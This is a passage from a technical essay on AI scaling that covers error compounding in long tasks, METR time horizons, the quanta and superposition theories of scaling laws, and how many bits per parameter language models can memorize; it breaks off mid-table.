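Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment that mainly varied model size. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any mistake is one of execution. They tested Qwen3 models from Alibaba with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models from Google with 4, 12 and 27 billion, running each 100 times. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

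All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the gains from size didn't seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues sensibly declined to fit a scaling law to at most four sizes per family, so their claim of "non-diminishing" gains is an impression from a few data points.

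The gains from using a larger model can't be due to extra knowledge. One possible explanation is that a larger model has several internal circuits for the same job, and their errors partly cancel. To imitate this, the team had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model answer each turn many times and took the majority answer. This helped only marginally, and less than using a larger model did. When the team tested the parts of the task separately, the models hardly ever failed to look up a number or add two numbers, but they made more mistakes when they had to keep track of a total.

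### Does the error rate stay constant?

The formula for $H$ assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, independent of what happened before. In the experiment, however, accuracy fell as the task went on. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have reached 69 turns, whereas a limit of 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of only 95.5%.

Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To explain the rest, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. They call this self-conditioning and suspect it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more wrong sums.

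Size helped with only one of these problems. Models of over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but their accuracy still fell when it contained their own mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped.

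Written reasoning also had a much larger effect than size on how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Neither DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, nor Kimi K2, with just over a trillion, could reliably add more than six without it. Among models that reasoned, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. Larger reasoning models still lasted for more turns than smaller ones when each turn contained ten words.

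Real tasks show a different pattern from the running total. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and records which of them each model completes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord had proposed that a model fails at a constant rate for every minute of human work, like a radioactive atom with a fixed chance of decaying. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to change:

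$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $H$ is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. He puts the typical $\kappa$ for AI models at about 0.6.

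The difference matters most far from the 50% mark. For a horizon of 10 hours, the formula gives:

| | $\kappa$ = 1 | $\kappa$ = 0.6 | $\kappa$ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A person who can do 10 hours of work half the time doesn't start to fail after 0.4 seconds, so the bottom row is more a warning about extrapolation than a forecast. METR fits a different S-shaped curve, and Hamilton found that the data aren't enough to tell which of the two is better. Much useful work needs about 99% reliability, and Ord notes that the two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

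The failure rate rises in the running-total experiment but falls on METR's tasks, probably in part because METR's tasks differ in difficulty. If a model fails quickly on the tasks that are beyond it and rarely on the others, the failure rate across all tasks falls with time, even if it is constant within each task. The rate could also fall because models check and correct their work. In the running-total experiment, every step was equally hard, and a single error counted as failure.

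The compounding argument is stronger if the failure rate falls as a task goes on. With $\kappa$ at 0.6, halving the failure rate on short tasks makes the 50% horizon 3.2 times as long, compared with twice as long at a constant rate. If errors fall with the size-dependent loss, the same rough guess as before, doubling the horizon would take about 3.3 times the parameters but only about twice the neurons. Returns measured in task length would then be close to constant, with each additional million neurons adding about as much to the horizon as the last million. This estimate only combines the formulas and leaves out the limits from data, but it shows that the shape of a loss curve is weak evidence about gains in usefulness.

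Hamilton found that stronger models have lower failure rates throughout, but he found no correlation between a model's size and $\kappa$. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the older models failed so early that their $\kappa$ values are unreliable.

### From longer tasks to revenue

Employers usually pay people for their time, so Sinha and colleagues suggest that the value of an AI system may depend on the length of the tasks it can finish. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online forum discussion of Ord's essays, Ben West considers a constant hourly wage, which would make a task that takes twice as long worth twice as much. He says that doubling the length of the tasks then couldn't make up for costs that more than double, but he thinks the constant wage is an implausibly simple assumption.

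Value may grow faster than task length, because a system that can do a whole project saves its user the trouble of dividing it up and checking the parts. In the Forethought essay, Ord says it is entirely possible that financial returns grow very quickly with a model's technical quality. They could even grow faster than the resources that developers put in. Marginal returns would then increase, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

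OpenAI has published two graphs showing its compute and its revenue both tripling every year. West asked whether they mean that the value of AI is keeping up with its exponentially rising cost. Ord replied that he believes the numbers, but not that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. For that to be true, revenue would have to grow in almost exact proportion to compute, even as OpenAI changed its training methods and began to run out of new customers. He thinks it more likely that rising revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. He doesn't think revenue would have risen tenfold if the company had increased its compute tenfold in one of those years.

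Nick Laing, another participant, suspected that OpenAI had chosen two graphs that happened to match, and predicted that the match wouldn't last. Ord's objection is more important, because even a lasting match wouldn't show the direction of cause and effect. A useful test would be to examine a company whose compute jumped for reasons unrelated to its sales.

A model's value also depends on the price of running it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compares a system that does human-level work for 10 cents an hour with one that does it for $10,000 an hour. The two are equally capable, but companies would try to use the cheap one for all kinds of jobs, while the expensive one might change little at first. Adding neurons raises the cost of both training and every answer. If the extra neurons push a model's price above a human wage, the model could be worth less even though it is more capable.

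A model's value to users can also differ from the revenue it earns its developer. If cheap models catch up quickly, as Gundlach and colleagues expect, users keep the benefits of scaling, but the company that paid for it can't charge much for a brief lead. In competition, however, a small advantage can be worth a lot, because a slightly better trading system or legal adviser may win nearly every time, just as a runner who is 1% faster does.

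### Progress since 2023

Progress in AI capabilities hasn't slowed over time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 forum post, reports that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicts slower growth once training on tasks uses a sizable share of developers' compute, because that share can't keep rising.

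Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 167. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But a point on this scale doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of usefulness, so a steady rise in the best score doesn't mean that usefulness rises steadily.

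METR's horizon has a more natural unit, but long horizons have become difficult to measure. METR estimates each horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes on tasks of known length, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the present tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Some parts of the range contain very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts six samples between two and four hours for one model, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and notes that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

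The length of the time horizon also depends on the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics and programming. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these areas.

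These trends all plot progress against time rather than neuron count. Between 2023 and 2026, developers also trained their models on more tasks with answers that a computer can check, let them reason for longer and improved the training data. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 set a new record on Epoch's index. So the improvement didn't come from more training compute, and it may not have come from a larger model either.

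Longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, measures how well models do when they have to answer without reasoning first. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, but it is very uncertain because the model got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To get a usable curve, the researchers had to add ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assume that the model would fail them all. If the increase is real, the model itself improved, but the cause could be its size, its data or its training.

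Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027 on. In the thread with Tremlett, he estimates that developers can increase training on tasks about tenfold before it uses as much compute as the initial training on text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also thinks benchmarks have become less representative, because training on tasks mainly improves abilities that a computer can check. His view is therefore compatible with METR's time horizons continuing to rise in 2026, particularly if developers spend more on each run.

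The running-total experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of size. Models from one family share most of their design, and better knowledge or planning can't help with the task. But models in a family can still differ in how much text they were trained on and how their developer finished the training, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of Kimi K3's total. DeepSeek's V4 models are larger, but two sizes are too few. A better test would train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same further training on tasks, and measure the longest task each can finish at a fixed cost per run. Plotting that length against the number of neurons would show whether each additional million neurons adds less than the previous million.

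## Why do language models need so many neurons?

Scaling laws don't explain why the loss falls at the rate it does, or why good performance takes millions of neurons. Researchers have developed two explanations in detail. One is that a larger model learns skills and facts that a smaller model has no room for. The other is that the smaller model already represents nearly everything, but packs its representations so tightly that they interfere with one another. Either would make the loss follow a power law, so it is hard to tell them apart by looking at a graph of the loss.

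### Common skills first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, called quanta. (This is unrelated to storing numbers with fewer bits, which is also called quantization.) A quantum could be a fact, such as the capital of Peru, or a skill, such as closing a bracket. Under this assumption, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns quanta in order of how often they are needed to predict the text.

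Suppose each token requires exactly one skill. Skill 1 is required for 1/2 of all tokens, skill 2 for 1/6, skill 3 for 1/12, and skill $k$ for $1/(k(k+1))$. These shares add up to 1, and a model that has learned the first $n$ skills lacks the required skill for $1/(n+1)$ of the tokens. If its loss is 2 nats higher on each of those tokens, its average extra loss is 2 nats with no skills, 0.2 with 9 skills, and 0.02 with 99. The first 9 skills reduce the loss by 1.8 nats, and the next 90 reduce it by 0.18.

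In this example, skill $k$ comes up roughly in proportion to $1/k^2$. More generally, let its share of the tokens be $k^{-(a+1)}/Z$, where $Z$ is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1, and let a missing skill cost $\Delta$ nats. Then the loss of a model with $n$ skills is

$$L(n) = L_\infty + \frac{\Delta}{Z}\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)} \approx L_\infty + C\,n^{-a}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta}{aZ}$$

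$L_\infty$ is the loss of a model that has every skill. The approximation replaces the sum with the integral of $k^{-(a+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity, which is $n^{-a}/a$. So if the frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too, with an exponent smaller by 1.

If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, $C n^{-a}$ is the size term of the Chinchilla formula. A scaling exponent of 0.35 then means that skill frequencies fall as $k^{-1.35}$, which gives:

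| Skill | Comes up once in | Tokens that still lack their skill once the model has learned it |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000th | 39,000 tokens | 7.4% |
| The millionth | 440 million tokens | 0.66% |
| The billionth | 4.9 trillion tokens | 0.06% |

Having a thousand times as many skills reduces the share of unmet needs by a factor of only 11, because each new skill is needed less often than the one before. On this account, diminishing returns in loss come from the text rather than from any fault in the network. A better network might store a skill in fewer neurons, but that wouldn't change how often the skill is needed.

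The quanta hypothesis also explains how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Learning the 1,000th skill hardly changes the average loss, since only one token in 39,000 needs it. But on a test made up entirely of such tokens, the model would go from failing to succeeding as soon as it learned that skill.

### How good is the evidence for quanta?

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on toy datasets, where they could choose the skill frequencies. Nobody has a list of the skills that language models learn, so for these models they grouped predictions by their gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which each parameter would have to change to improve a particular prediction, so two predictions with similar gradients probably rely on the same part of the model. The groups gave a varied set of skills, and their frequencies roughly followed a power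 law that fits the measured scaling exponent, though Michaud and colleagues call this result tentative. The result also depends on how finely the method divides up the predictions, for example whether it counts adding two-digit numbers as one skill or as a separate skill for each pair of numbers.

The derivation also assumes that every skill takes the same number of neurons. A method of proof presumably takes more than the name of a capital, and if rarer skills generally took more, the loss would fall more slowly with the number of neurons than with the number of skills. The derivation further assumes that predicting each token requires only one skill, although predicting the total on a French invoice requires both arithmetic and French.

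A comparison with data scaling is less favourable to the simplest version. Suppose a model has to see a skill a fixed number of times before it learns it. With $D$ training tokens, it can then learn every skill up to the one that comes up just often enough, and the number of these skills grows as $D^{1/(a+1)}$. Putting this into the formula for the loss gives a scaling exponent for data of

$$\beta = \frac{a}{a+1}$$

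which is always smaller than the exponent for size, $a$. For the original Chinchilla fit, with $a$ = 0.34, it predicts 0.25, which is close to the fitted 0.28. But the corrected fit has exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, and the formula predicts 0.26 for data. Kaplan's exponents, 0.076 and 0.095, are also the wrong way round. The simplest version therefore fails on two of the three fits. One could rescue it by supposing that models learn a rare skill from fewer examples once they know related ones, which seems plausible but adds an assumption chosen to fit.

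### The value of a rare skill

Under the quanta hypothesis, scaling has no natural stopping point. As long as skill frequencies keep following the same power law and the developer has enough text, each doubling of the number of skills a model learns removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss.

However, training text is limited, so the rarest skills may never appear in it. The millionth skill would appear about 3,200 times in Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, but the billionth probably wouldn't appear at all. A developer who wanted a model to learn the billionth skill would have to find or write suitable text, because adding neurons alone wouldn't help.

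The loss weights each skill by how often it comes up, but users may weight skills quite differently. For the millionth skill to add as much value as the 1,000th, each use would have to be worth about 11,000 times as much. That is a large ratio, but a common skill can be as minor as putting a space after a comma, while a rare one might be recognising an unusual drug interaction. A skill that is rare per token can also be used regularly. If a service produced a trillion tokens a day with the same mix of needs as the training text, it would use the millionth skill about 2,300 times a day.

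Results from DeepSeek's two V4 models fit the idea that extra neurons hold rare knowledge. V4-Pro beat the smaller V4-Flash by 25 points on the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, but by only 1.4 points on MMLU, which covers more commonly taught material. Part of that contrast arises because MMLU scores have less room to improve, and two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

### Three features in two dimensions

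The second explanation starts from superposition, the storage of more features than a model has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built the standard toy model of superposition in 2022. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the toy model gives each feature a direction, multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value, and adds the results. A decoder then estimates the values from the sum.

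Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a model can store three features in them by placing the features' directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the decoder measures how far the stored vector points in that feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero, as a simple activation function does.

| Active features, each with value 1 | Raw readings | After turning negatives into zero |
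|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder makes no mistake when only one of the three features is active, even though they share two dimensions. When two are active, each reading is half its true value. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so the stored vector is the same as if none were active. This disturbance between overlapping features is called interference.

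Interference does more harm when features are often active together. If each of the three features is active half the time, at least two of them coincide in 50% of cases. If each is active 1% of the time, they coincide in only 0.03% of cases, so adding the third feature does almost no harm. Most features of text are sparse like this, since few sentences are about both Peru and brackets. In the toy model, training therefore finds arrangements with more features than dimensions.

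The cut-off at zero is essential. The survey gives the example of two sparse features stored in a single dimension. A decoder that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly as they become sparser, while a purely linear decoder always misses at least half of the variation in each.

### From overlap to a scaling law

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of this toy model to study how the loss falls with width. The overlap of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If two vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in a space with $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is $1/m$, because the squares of a vector's $m$ entries add up to 1 and no direction is special. At GPT-2 XL's width of 1,600, a typical overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt{1600}$, or 0.025.

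When one feature is active, each of the others picks up a false signal equal to its overlap with the active one. The toy model uses squared error, so the error from interference is proportional to $1/m$, and doubling the width $m$ halves it. This step doesn't depend on how often each feature occurs, which is why Liu and colleagues expected the result to hold for many kinds of data.

Liu and colleagues' larger toy models had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. On average, one feature was active at a time. Each model compressed the features into $m$ numbers, expanded them again with the same weights, and set negative values to zero. To control how much superposition the models used, Liu and colleagues changed a setting called weight decay, which normally shrinks weights during training. With ordinary weight decay, the models kept vectors only for the most common features, about one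 per dimension. Reversing the setting so that it pushed every vector towards length 1 made the models keep all 10,240.

They tried three patterns of feature frequency. When the model dropped the rare features, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When it kept all the features, the loss was both lower and close to a power law in every case:

| How feature frequency falls with rank | Scaling exponent for width, all features kept |
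|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| As a power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| In a straight line | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

A model that drops rare features behaves as the quanta hypothesis describes. Almost all of its loss comes from active features it never learned. If feature frequencies fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the scaling exponent is $\alpha - 1$, as in the derivation above. Liu and colleagues note this match themselves. The two explanations can therefore be seen as two ways a single toy model can run short of capacity.

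When feature frequencies fall as $k^{-1.2}$ and there are many more features than dimensions, a model that drops rare features has a scaling exponent of about 0.2, so it needs 32 times the width to halve its loss, while a model that keeps every feature needs only twice the width.

The rule has an exception when feature frequencies are very uneven. In a second set of toy models, with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, the exponent stayed near 1 until $\alpha$ reached about 1.5 and then rose towards $2(\alpha - 1)$. A space of width $m$ can hold only about $m^2/2$ well-separated directions, or 50 at a width of 10. Any further features have to crowd together, and if they are rare enough, crowding them gives the lowest loss. Letting more features be active at once raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

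### Four families of open models

Language models don't come with a list of their features, so Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features. The last part of a model, the output head, contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by how well that token's vector matches the vector from the last layer. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but each vector usually has only a few thousand numbers, so the token vectors have to overlap.

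The study examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a vector of substantial length, so the models represented even the rare tokens. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, which is in the range where the toy model predicts that the loss from interference also falls as $1/m$.

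Models probably don't drop rare tokens. If token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1 and the vocabulary is 50,000, a model with room for only the 1,600 most common tokens would have no vector for about 30% of the tokens in a text. Doubling the width would lower this only to 24%. Models evidently do much better than that. But this comparison applies only to tokens, and a model with a vector for every word can still lack the fact it needs to predict the next one.

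Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of each model on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_{\backslash m}$$

where $L_{\backslash m}$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width. The exponent $\alpha_m$ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts but about two standard errors below it. The Chinchilla models' exponent for width, 0.88, is similar.

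The fit has 18 adjustable numbers. Two of them, the exponent and $C_m$, are shared by all models and texts. The other 16 are the floors $L_{\backslash m}$, one for each combination of a family and a text. Separate floors are reasonable because families differ in their training data and tokens. But they also give the fit a lot of freedom, and as with Chinchilla, the exponent depends on the fitted values of the floors.

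### Does the exponent identify the cause?

In these families, wider models also have more layers, more neurons and more parameters. The number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.5, so anything that improves the loss with size would also make it improve with width. Liu and colleagues recognize this, and suppose that one part of the loss comes from representing features and depends on width, while another comes from processing them and depends on the number of layers. If developers keep the two parts roughly balanced, both fall at about the same rate, and the total would still have an exponent near 1. But Liu and colleagues say they don't know how the processing part depends on the number of layers, so the balance is an assumption.

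Other theories can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite one in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, so averaging over $m$ of them leaves an error proportional to $1/m$. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than their task requires. The quanta hypothesis could also produce an exponent of 0.91 if the number of skills learned grew in proportion to width and the frequency of the $k$-th most common skill fell as $k^{-1.91}$. Nobody can measure those frequencies independently, so the hypothesis can fit almost any exponent and is hard to refute.

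The survey similarly concludes that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output head but don't identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network, because Liu and colleagues didn't examine the intermediate layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes testing whether the amount of interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change. Such a test would be more convincing than a matching exponent. For example, a developer could train models of the same size with different amounts of overlap and check whether the loss differs by the predicted amount.

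### Is widening running out?

Liu and colleagues draw a conclusion close to step 3 of the argument. They suggest that if interference explains the scaling laws, this kind of scaling is reaching its limits, because making models wider is still possible but has become inefficient.

GPT-3's limited size adds about 0.06 nats to its loss. Suppose that interference causes half of this. Doubling the width with the same number of layers would then remove 0.015 nats, while increasing the number of parameters from 175 billion to about 700 billion. The next doubling would remove half as much loss as the first and add four times as many parameters.

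Their remedy is to encourage superposition, which could let smaller models match larger ones. Their example is nGPT, which keeps the model's vectors at length 1, much like the reversed weight decay in the toy experiments. It trains faster and performs better than a standard design. They attribute this to superposition, but nGPT also differs from a standard model in other ways, and they didn't train any language models themselves to separate the causes.

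There is also a tension in the proposal. The toy models improved greatly when they went from dropping rare features to keeping them all, but by Liu and colleagues' own account, language models already keep all their tokens. What remains is to arrange the vectors better, and geometry limits how much that can achieve. For $\nu$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between different vectors can't be lower than

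$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}$$

For three vectors in two dimensions, this limit is 1/4. Vectors spaced 120 degrees apart reach it exactly, with overlaps of −0.5. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the limit is close to $1/m$, which random directions already reach on average.

A better arrangement can move the overlap to where it does less harm, for example by giving common features more room or by putting features close together only if they rarely occur in the same text. Trained vectors may also be further from the limit than random ones, since words that can follow the same phrase, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", tend to point in similar directions. Packing could probably improve somewhat, but the toy experiments don't show that a language model could gain as much as the toy models did. Computing with overlapping features is also harder than storing them, which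 limits packing further.

### Width is not the number of neurons

The $m$ in this theory is the model's width, which has contributed little to the recent growth in neurons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 have 15 and 54 times as many neurons as GPT-3, but both are narrower (7,168 against 12,288). If only interference in the output head mattered, V4-Pro's size-dependent loss would be 1.7 times GPT-3's. Yet V4-Pro is a far stronger model. Much of the improvement is due to better data and training, but DeepSeek would be unlikely to pay for 72 million neurons if they did nothing.

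Liu and colleagues noticed that developers seemed mostly to add layers between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, and predicted that losses from processing would matter more than losses from limited width in models of that size. But V4-Pro and K3 have no more layers than GPT-3, and their extra neurons are in additional experts.

That pattern is easier to explain if neurons store skills and facts. An expert that runs only for certain tokens is a good place to store knowledge that only those tokens need. But experts could also reduce a different kind of interference, between features that share neurons rather than dimensions. A neuron in an expert that isn't running contributes nothing, so features stored in different experts interfere with each other less.

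Sharing neurons could affect reasoning as well as memory. A person solving a puzzle has to keep it in mind while trying out possible answers. In his blog post on intelligence and neuron count, Scott Alexander speculates that less sharing would keep the puzzle clear for longer before it fades into noise.

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives this idea some indirect support, since larger models kept an accurate total for longer on a task that needed no outside knowledge. Nobody measured interference in those models, so the improvement could come from less interference or from a more reliable method of keeping track, which would count as a skill under the quanta hypothesis.

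### What brains can and can't add

*Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* takes much of its evidence from brains. The number of neurons in the cerebral cortex predicts an animal's intelligence better than brain size does, even when brain size is measured relative to body size. Crows and parrots, for example, are very clever despite having small brains, which are full of tiny neurons.

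This is weak evidence about language models. Species differ in many other ways, including how their neurons connect and how long they spend learning, so a correlation across species can't isolate the effect of neuron count. The correlation also leaves out neurons outside the cortex, such as those in the cerebellum, so applying it to a model would require deciding which of the model's neurons correspond to the cortex. Among humans, larger brains go with somewhat higher IQ on average, but Alexander knows of no study that has compared IQ with neuron counts, and counting neurons involves dissolving the brain.

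An artificial neuron is also much simpler than a biological one, and a language model's loss depends more on its parameter count than on its neuron count. Even if ranking animals such as crows and monkeys by neuron count perfectly matched ranking them by intelligence, that would only show that more neurons go with more intelligence. The argument about diminishing returns depends on how much each additional million neurons helps, which can't be calculated from a ranking.

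Alexander quotes a friend who gives a reason for large networks that doesn't depend on brains. A network with more neurons than it needs can represent the right solution in many ways, so training is likely to find one sooner. A network of the minimum size might be able to represent the solution, but training might not find it. In that case, some neurons would be useful only during training, and a developer could remove them afterwards.

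### Rare knowledge or less interference?

A developer could distinguish the two main explanations by checking which tokens a model predicts better as it grows. If extra neurons hold rare knowledge, most of the improvement should be on tokens that depend on something the smaller model hadn't learned, and predictions of common tokens should hardly change. If extra neurons reduce interference, predictions should improve a little on almost all tokens, including those that depend on facts the smaller model had clearly learned but sometimes got wrong. Both effects could occur in the same model, and their relative importance could change with size.

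The balance between neurons that hold rare knowledge and neurons that only keep features apart matters for both the argument and the reply. To the extent that neurons hold rare knowledge, a developer who removes them loses some of it, unless fewer neurons could hold the same knowledge. Further scaling is then worth as much as the next million rare skills, which could be very little for a customer-service chatbot and a great deal for a model that does medical research. Where neurons only keep features apart, users don't benefit from the neurons themselves. Arranging the features better could make some of these neurons unnecessary, so a high neuron count would partly reflect poor packing, as the reply suggests.

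## How much can a given number of neurons hold?

If today's models are poorly packed, their parameters should store much less information than they could. Researchers can test this by training a model on data with an exactly known information content, then working out how much of it the model retained. They report the result in bits per parameter, which is easy to convert to bits per neuron.

### Random tokens

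In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely options. Specifying one of 2,048 options takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. One sequence never helps predict another, so a model can only beat guessing by memorizing.

The model's probabilities show how much it has memorized. A guess gives the right token a probability of 1/2,048, which corresponds to a loss of 11 bits. If the trained model gives that token a probability of 1/4, its loss is only 2 bits, so it has memorized the other 9. Adding up these reductions in loss over all tokens gives the total memorized from the dataset. As the dataset grows, this total rises until the model is full and then levels off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the maximum was about 25 million bits,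 or 3.65 bits per parameter.

The models in this experiment had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters and held about 3.6 bits per parameter on average, with individual values from 2.9 to 3.9. The values fell with width among one-layer models and rose with width among eight-layer models, so the results don't clearly show that larger models hold more or less per parameter. These values are lower bounds, because a better training method might fit more into the same model.

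Numerical precision made little difference. Most of the models used 16 bits of memory for each parameter. Repeating the experiment with 32 bits raised the average amount memorized from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, only 9% more for twice the memory, so most of the bits in a parameter don't store anything the model can recall.

### Invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured knowledge instead of random tokens. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and gender, and wrote short biographies of them in ordinary English. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it carried 16 bits. One person's attributes came to 47.6 bits, plus a few bits for the name.

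Only the tokens that carry facts count towards the total, so predicting a stock phrase such as "was born on" doesn't count. GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter when they had seen every fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. The figure hardly depended on the model's depth or width. At this rate, a model would need about 260 million parameters to store the facts about 10 million invented people. After some further training, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about people's birthdays.

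When the models had seen each fact only 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter.

### Two bits or nearly four?

Part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits may come from the length of training. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. A dataset just large enough to fill their 6.86-million-parameter model has about 36,000 sequences, so the model would see each one more than 50,000 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and found 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000.

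The two methods also treat partial memories differently from perfect recall. Tan and colleagues trained a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, on top of a frozen Qwen2.5 model. The adapter held 1.9 bits per parameter when it retained 93% of 1,600 sequences, and 2.2 bits when it retained only 54% of 3,200. The result of a random-token test is the highest total, even if the model remembers every sequence badly. Allen-Zhu and Li also count partial memories, but their models recalled nearly everything only up to about 1.8 bits per parameter. Their models also had to learn how English sentences express the facts, which is not included in the bit count.

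Capacity also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a 2026 paper on when networks switch from memorizing to generalizing, reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorized random labels. So 2 to 4 bits per parameter is a reasonable range for language models, but it doesn't apply to every task.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, seem at first to have found a far higher capacity. They trained one-layer models on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest model that recalled all of them. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, a width of 19 was enough, which in this design means 76 neurons. To store the 700,000 bits in those facts, the 4,617 parameters in the attention and feed-forward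 parts would have to hold 152 bits each.

But most of the information was probably in the table of token vectors. Every subject and object had its own token, and so its own vector, and the table grew with the number of facts until it made up 99% of all parameters. With the table included, the model held 2.2 bits per parameter. In another test, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of subjects and objects from 9,216 to 96, which made the table much smaller. The width the model needed rose from 6 to 45. Both versions held roughly 2 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted. Dividing the number of facts by the number of neurons can therefore be very misleading.

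### Kilobytes per neuron

A neuron's share of the storage is its number of incoming and outgoing weights times the bits per parameter. In GPT-2 XL that is 3,200 × 3.6 = 11,520 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Parameters per neuron | Storage per neuron at 2 bits | Storage per neuron at 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
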